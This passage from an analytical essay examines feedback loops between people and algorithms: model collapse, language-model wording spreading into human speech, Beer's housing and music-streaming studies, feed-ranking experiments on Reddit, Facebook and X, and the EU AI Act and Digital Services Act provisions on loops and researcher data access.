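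Platforms can also run experiments. Twitter kept one group of users on a reverse chronological feed and gave another a personalised one. As Pedreschi and colleagues recount, the personalised feed substantially amplified political messages, and mainstream parties of the right gained more than those of the left. This is much better evidence than a simulation, because the group with the chronological feed provides a real baseline. But those users still read posts by people who had presumably learnt over the years what the ranking system rewards. The experiment measured how ranking changed a reader's feed, but it could not remove the effect that years of ranking had already had on the posts, and Beer's worry about accumulated layers applies to that earlier effect.

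Researchers outside the companies can ask volunteers to donate their data, which often cover months or years. The data usually show what people did but not what they thought. They can also show that a loop is weak. According to *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, an analysis of Google results from about 4,000 donors found very little personalisation.

### Machine wording in human language

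A recommender chooses among things that already exist, whereas a language model produces new text, which people may copy and developers may use to train the next model. Training models on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse. Suppose, for example, that one sentence in 1,000 contains a rare word, and a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the word. If it doesn't, the model will never write the word, and a later model trained only on its output can't recover it.

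Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), reviewing this research in *Technohybridism*, credit Shumailov and colleagues with showing in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model output makes the rare parts of the original data disappear. Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that quality or diversity declines with each generation unless each one gets enough fresh human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it. In the invented example, the rare word would then stay in the training data. Collapse is therefore a risk when developers discard their older data, but the police in Northside don't have the equivalent option of keeping it.

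The social loop could continue even if nobody ever trained another model, because people read a model's wording, use some of it themselves and pass it on. Machine-assisted text was already common in 2024. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts. They also cite two studies by Liang and colleagues. In one, Liang's team estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of peer reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In the other, the team put the machine-assisted share of text in late 2024 at about 14% for United Nations press releases and up to 24% for corporate ones.

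These figures measure how much text models helped to write, not how much they changed the language. Unscripted speech is better evidence of that change, because speakers are not pasting in a model's sentences. Yakura and colleagues, whom Liapis and Panagopoulos also cite, found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. The rise could have other causes, since words go in and out of fashion anyway. But the same study found that people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them, which makes it a good deal more credible that models caused the rise. Neither finding shows that people now mean anything different by what they say.

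Liapis and Panagopoulos propose a way to separate machines' effect on wording from ordinary change. They take one area of writing at a time, such as abstracts in a single field, and define the counterfactual baseline as the wording that would have circulated if nobody had taken up any machine-generated text. The change due to machines is the difference between the actual wording and that baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that a phrase appeared in 2% of a field's abstracts in 2022 and 6% in 2025, and that before 2022 it had been gaining half a percentage point a year. Continuing that trend gives a 2025 baseline of 3.5%, so machines account for 2.5 points of the 4-point rise.

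On this account, generated text changes nothing unless people take it up and keep using it. A phrase in an organisation's template therefore matters more than the same phrase in a thousand forgotten emails. If people select only wording that would have circulated anyway, the difference from the baseline is zero, however much of the text came from a machine. Small effects can also add up. If a fixed machine repertoire replaced 5% of a field's remaining stock phrases each year, about 40% of the original phrases would be gone after ten years. Because many people use the same few models, their choices tend to push in the same direction. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made the stories more alike, much as recommendations made purchases more alike in the 2025 simulation.

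*Technohybridism* is a conceptual paper and doesn't estimate a baseline for any real field. Estimating one is hard. Projecting an old trend forward becomes less reliable every year, because a field's vocabulary would have changed unpredictably even without language models. Comparing the field with one whose members rarely use language models avoids that problem, but only as long as those members don't pick up the new wording from other people's papers.

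## Who can change a loop, 2023 to 2026

Near the end of the 2022 article, Beer asks whether there is "much possibility for alteration or adjustment" of coils already in place. He leaves the question open and proposes no regulation. Since then he has written a book on automation and worked on interview studies of people who use algorithms in housing and music. This work gives a better idea of who can change a loop, and how much, though it was not designed to test the concept of the recursive society.

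### The will to automate

Beer's book *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* came out in 2023. In a review of the same title, Ural (2023) explains that Beer places algorithmic systems on two scales, based on how much people are involved and how much anyone can know about what the system does. Systems keep shifting along both. Blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, attracts users because it keeps people out. Elsewhere, organisations worried about errors bring people back in as quality control. Some machine learning involves people so little that its decisions become mysterious.

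Beer calls the drive behind these shifts the "will to automate", adapting the philosopher Michel Foucault's "will to know". Roughly, he means that organisations pursue automation as a goal in itself, before anyone has shown that a particular task needs it. If this is right, it would matter for loops because each step a firm automates removes a point where somebody might have redirected the loop. Ural praises the idea highly but doesn't ask how strong the drive is in an ordinary business. Beer's housing research comes closer to an answer.

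### Landlords and letting agents

From January 2022 to December 2023, Beer worked with Alison Wallace, a housing researcher at York, and three other colleagues on the tools that landlords and lenders in England use to assess applicants. A landlord may pay a referencing firm to check a would-be tenant's identity, credit history, income and past rent. Some firms use Open Banking to read the transactions in an applicant's current account, with the applicant's permission. The team interviewed 121 people, among them landlords, letting agents, referencing firms, mortgage lenders, insurers and tenants.

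In *Automation hesitancy*, Beer, Wallace and colleagues (2023) analysed 50 of these interviews, all on private renting, where they expected automation to be particularly advanced. They found that people approached automation warily. Someone at one referencing firm said a person reviewed every report and the firm had insured itself against human and technical error. An interviewee at another firm called the process at least 95% "tech-driven", with a quick human review for borderline cases. An interviewee from a property platform described a service that looked fully automated to tenants but depended on 50 people in a room.

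The team calls this wariness automation hesitancy. People don't fully trust the systems, so they keep a person involved at certain points, but most still expect to automate more later. One interviewee complained of "landlord inertia" and predicted that a younger generation would get over it. The will to automate is present in this market, but firms act on it slowly and cautiously, and only as they become confident in each step.

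For *Valuing the manual* (2024), Beer, Wallace and colleagues searched the interviews for the word "manual". Interviewees used it for filling in forms, checking information and approving decisions, which correspond to the input, processing and output of an information system. Following Koopman, the team notes that these phases form a loop, so a person can in principle intervene at any point. In practice, one social landlord accepted two months of bank statements from applicants who didn't want to use Open Banking. At another, a member of staff decided any application with high-risk answers on more than two points.

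How much a human check can change depends on what the checker knows. A referencer who phones an employer gets information that the scoring system did not produce, much as the CDC's figures gave researchers a check on Google's flu estimates. A reviewer who spends "a minute or two" making sure that a report looks right has little information to correct it with. Manual checks can also influence what is automated later. The interviewee whose firm reviewed every report expected the firm to start by automating cases where it had already checked the person or employer. Staff of a large, familiar company might then pass immediately, while someone at a new business waited for a phone call.

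The interviews are good evidence that firms hesitate, but weaker evidence that human judgement changes who gets a home. The researchers relied on interviewees' accounts of their own work, and firms have an obvious reason to say that a person is in charge. Nobody compared decisions made with and without a human check.

Tenants have much less room to intervene. *Algorithmic tenancies and the ordinal tenant* (Wallace, Beer and colleagues, 2025) combines the 50 private-renting interviews with a survey of landlords. It appeared online in January 2025 and in an issue of *Housing Studies* a year later, according to the University of York. An "ordinal tenant" is a renter whose access to a home depends on a score or rank, an idea taken from Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy's work on societies that constantly rank people. Wallace, Beer and colleagues warn that the tools may invade privacy and shut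 out already marginalised groups.

Ciocănel, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Open Banking and data reassurance*, point out that Open Banking came with a promise that consumers would benefit from their own data. Its use in renting is "off-label". But Wallace (2025) finds that tenants have limited control and face growing pressure to manage what their accounts show. Tenants can tidy up their spending before they apply, which is a form of the reflexivity that Carrigan accused Beer of neglecting. They do so on the landlord's terms, though, because a landlord with several applicants can still reject anyone who won't share the data.

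A vignette in *Finding a Place to Live in an Ordinal Society* shows how this might go wrong. Jordan has a new job with a good salary, but the system flags a recent rise in medical spending as irregular and gives an "amber" rating. The landlord asks for six months' rent in advance, which Jordan can't afford. If Jordan borrowed the money, the repayments would appear in the bank record that the next landlord's system read, starting a loop. This last step is hypothetical. The housing studies don't trace tenants from one application to the next, so they show that the parts of such a loop exist, but not how often the full loop occurs.

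The project's final summary, on the University of York's *Code encounters* page, reports hesitancy and respect for human input alongside growing automation and wider data collection. The hesitancy seems to slow the loops more than it redirects them.

### Listeners who manage their recommendations

Music listeners have more control, and Beer returned to them in a study with Víctor Ávila Torres of the University of Lincoln. *Music streaming, cultural consumption and the everyday routines of algorithm management* (Ávila Torres and Beer, 2025) draws on interviews with 36 listeners in Mexico, aged 18 to 60, which included listening to music together. The interviews took place in 2016 and 2017, only a few years after Spotify reached Mexico, so they describe an early stage of streaming there.

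The listeners trusted a service when it helped them do what they wanted, such as find new music or explore a genre. Israel, a student, let a service continue from one song and skipped whatever he didn't enjoy, expecting the service to learn. Pamela, who had just fallen in love, chose her own songs because she doubted that the recommendations would suit her mood. Maria, another student, often used YouTube because she couldn't skip freely on Spotify's free version. Listeners influence what plays next, but within limits set by the service, the subscription and sometimes their phone's data allowance. Ávila Torres and Beer call this "constrained agency", a phrase they take from the media scholar David Hesmondhalgh.

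Two listeners, Raúl and Israel, influenced the loop of music recommendations while taking part in it. Raúl, a designer and musician, let his phone pick the music on long drives around Mexico City and saved the songs he liked to a list of favourites. When he was tired of experimenting, he played the list. The list felt like his own choice, and in a way it was, but it included songs that the recommendation system had found for him. When Israel skipped a song, that also became data for the next round of recommendations.

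The findings support Beer's claim that nobody in these settings is completely outside the loops, but they weaken the gloomier conclusion that nobody can do much about them. People can also partly get outside the loops, for example by phoning an employer or, in Mexico at the time, buying a counterfeit CD from a market stall, though this is easier for some than for others. A bored listener can easily skip a song or change services, whereas a tenant who refuses a check may lose the home. The streaming study probably overstates how active listeners are in general, since the researchers chose people who already used streaming services actively.

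### Why one bias test is not enough

Individual steering does little for people who don't know that a system has scored them. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, March 2022), which appeared shortly before Beer's article, reviews what regulators and campaigners might do. It starts with harms such as those of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, a police ranking that gave priority to people who already had more contact with officers. Patrols guided by the list led to more contacts, which then went back into the software.

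The usual test for bias compares how a program treats different groups at one time. Matias and Wright argue that such tests suit systems meant to act as impartial judges, and that adaptive systems work more like mirrors of what people already do. An auditor can still measure a disparity on any given day, so they go too far in saying that nobody can test an adaptive system for bias. But the result may be out of date a month later, once people and the system have reacted to each other. In the patrol example, an audit on the first day would miss how far the records later diverge. Equal treatment may also be the wrong goal. When Reddit's ranking spread stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence in 2014, spreading stolen photographs of men just as widely would not have helped.

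They then review the possible remedies, none of which is reliable. A government can ban a system, as Santa Cruz, California (the review mistakenly has Santa Clara), did in 2020 when it became the first US city to ban predictive policing. But a ban on the programs that filter online abuse could expose millions of people to it. A company can change its algorithm, though companies rarely publish evidence of the results. It can also exclude people who push a loop in a harmful direction, as Reddit did when it quarantined and later banned communities that had manipulated its rankings.

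Developers can also test a system on simulated users before release, if the simulation is realistic enough. Regulators can act after harm occurs, but may struggle to prove deception when the makers couldn't predict what the system would do. Small field experiments, with public consent and oversight, can show whether a policy works before it applies to everyone. Matias and Wright are sceptical about simply collecting less data, since they know of no evidence that it changes loops for the better. They also doubt that hiring more diverse teams is enough when new staff have little power over senior managers.

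In 2012, after pressure from mental health groups, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Users who promoted this content adapted, for instance by misspelling tags ("thyghgapp"), and the content became more popular. Matias and Wright conclude that the campaigners had unknowingly made the platform more harmful. The evasion is clear, but the rise in popularity is harder to attribute to the restrictions, because nobody knows how the content would have spread without them. When a company blocks a word, it changes only one part of the loop, and people who want the content can switch to another word.

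### What experiments have added

One way to change a loop is to change what users do, without altering the software. Matias (2023) tried this on Reddit in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*. In some of 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable sources, a message encouraged readers to check the facts. Readers did more checking, and Reddit's ranking system moved the articles down by as much as 25 places on average, enough to take an article off the front page.

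Switching an algorithm off has had less encouraging results. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

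For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative positions on several issues, but people who moved the other way did not shift back. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed because the users still followed them.

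This is the best evidence so far on Beer's open question. The algorithm's earlier selections had become part of users' own settings, which stayed in place after the algorithm was removed. Seven weeks is too short to show that the effect is permanent, and users could unfollow the accounts at any time. But anyone who wants to undo a loop has to deal with the changes it has already made as well as the program that runs it.

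### The duty in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in naming feedback loops. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and some police work, and AI safety components in certain regulated products can also count. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining loops with suitable measures. For example, a lender whose program learns only from the customers it accepts might approve a few borderline applicants at random to find out whether its refusals are justified.

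The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no developer has to comply as of December 2026. The Act also offers little for coils already in place, because systems on the market before the rules start to apply are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

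The Act also misses some loops. Low credit scores can lead to missed payments, which lead to more low scores, but the duty doesn't apply if the scoring program never learns. The Act is aimed mainly at what Pagan and colleagues call model loops. Music recommendations are not on the high-risk list, and a program that sends patrols to districts seems to fall outside it too, because the police entries mostly concern assessments of individuals. The tenants in Beer's research live outside the EU.

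### Access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with a different obstacle, the secrecy that researchers have complained about since Google Flu Trends. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against those risks, can apply for internal data through a national regulator. A separate provision gives researchers access to data already public on the platform.

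Researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Those rules mention records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of platforms' own tests. This is close to what Pedreschi and colleagues said researchers need to trace a loop. However, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, which are likely to include details of how it retrains its system.

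Access to public data has a longer but rather poor record. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Even full access to public posts would not be enough to trace a loop, because the posts don't show which users the ranking system showed them to.

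### Loops that cross several systems

Both laws mostly deal with one company's system at a time. Suppose a tenant misses a payment and a credit agency lowers their score. A referencing firm uses the score to rate the tenant amber, the landlord demands more rent in advance, and the tenant's savings run out. A lender's program then refuses them a loan because their account is empty. Each system has recorded something true. Even if Article 15(4) applied to all of them, each developer could show that its own outputs weren't distorting its own inputs, and the tenant would be no better off.

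The AI Act's rules on monitoring after release call for developers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". But the referencing firm can't see the lender's records or change the lender's program. Responsibility can be hard to place even for a single system. Matias and Wright recount that the city of Chicago commissioned its list, a university developed it and the US Department of Justice funded it. The city dropped it in 2020 after years of lawsuits, critical research and public pressure. Companies can use this confusion to their advantage. Nick Clegg, then at Facebook, argued in 2021 that the company bears less responsibility for what its algorithms do because they respond to unpredictable people.

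Stock markets offer a partial model. In 2010 trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, which limit or halt trading when prices move too sharply. Nobody has to establish which program started the fall, because the rule applies to the exchange where they all trade. This works because prices are public and crashes happen quickly. Tenants' loops take years, and the evidence is scattered among banks, agencies and landlords. To find them, an authority would have to follow the same people across all those records, with strict protection for their privacy, and compare them with similar people whom the first system had treated differently. Neither EU law makes anyone responsible for doing this.
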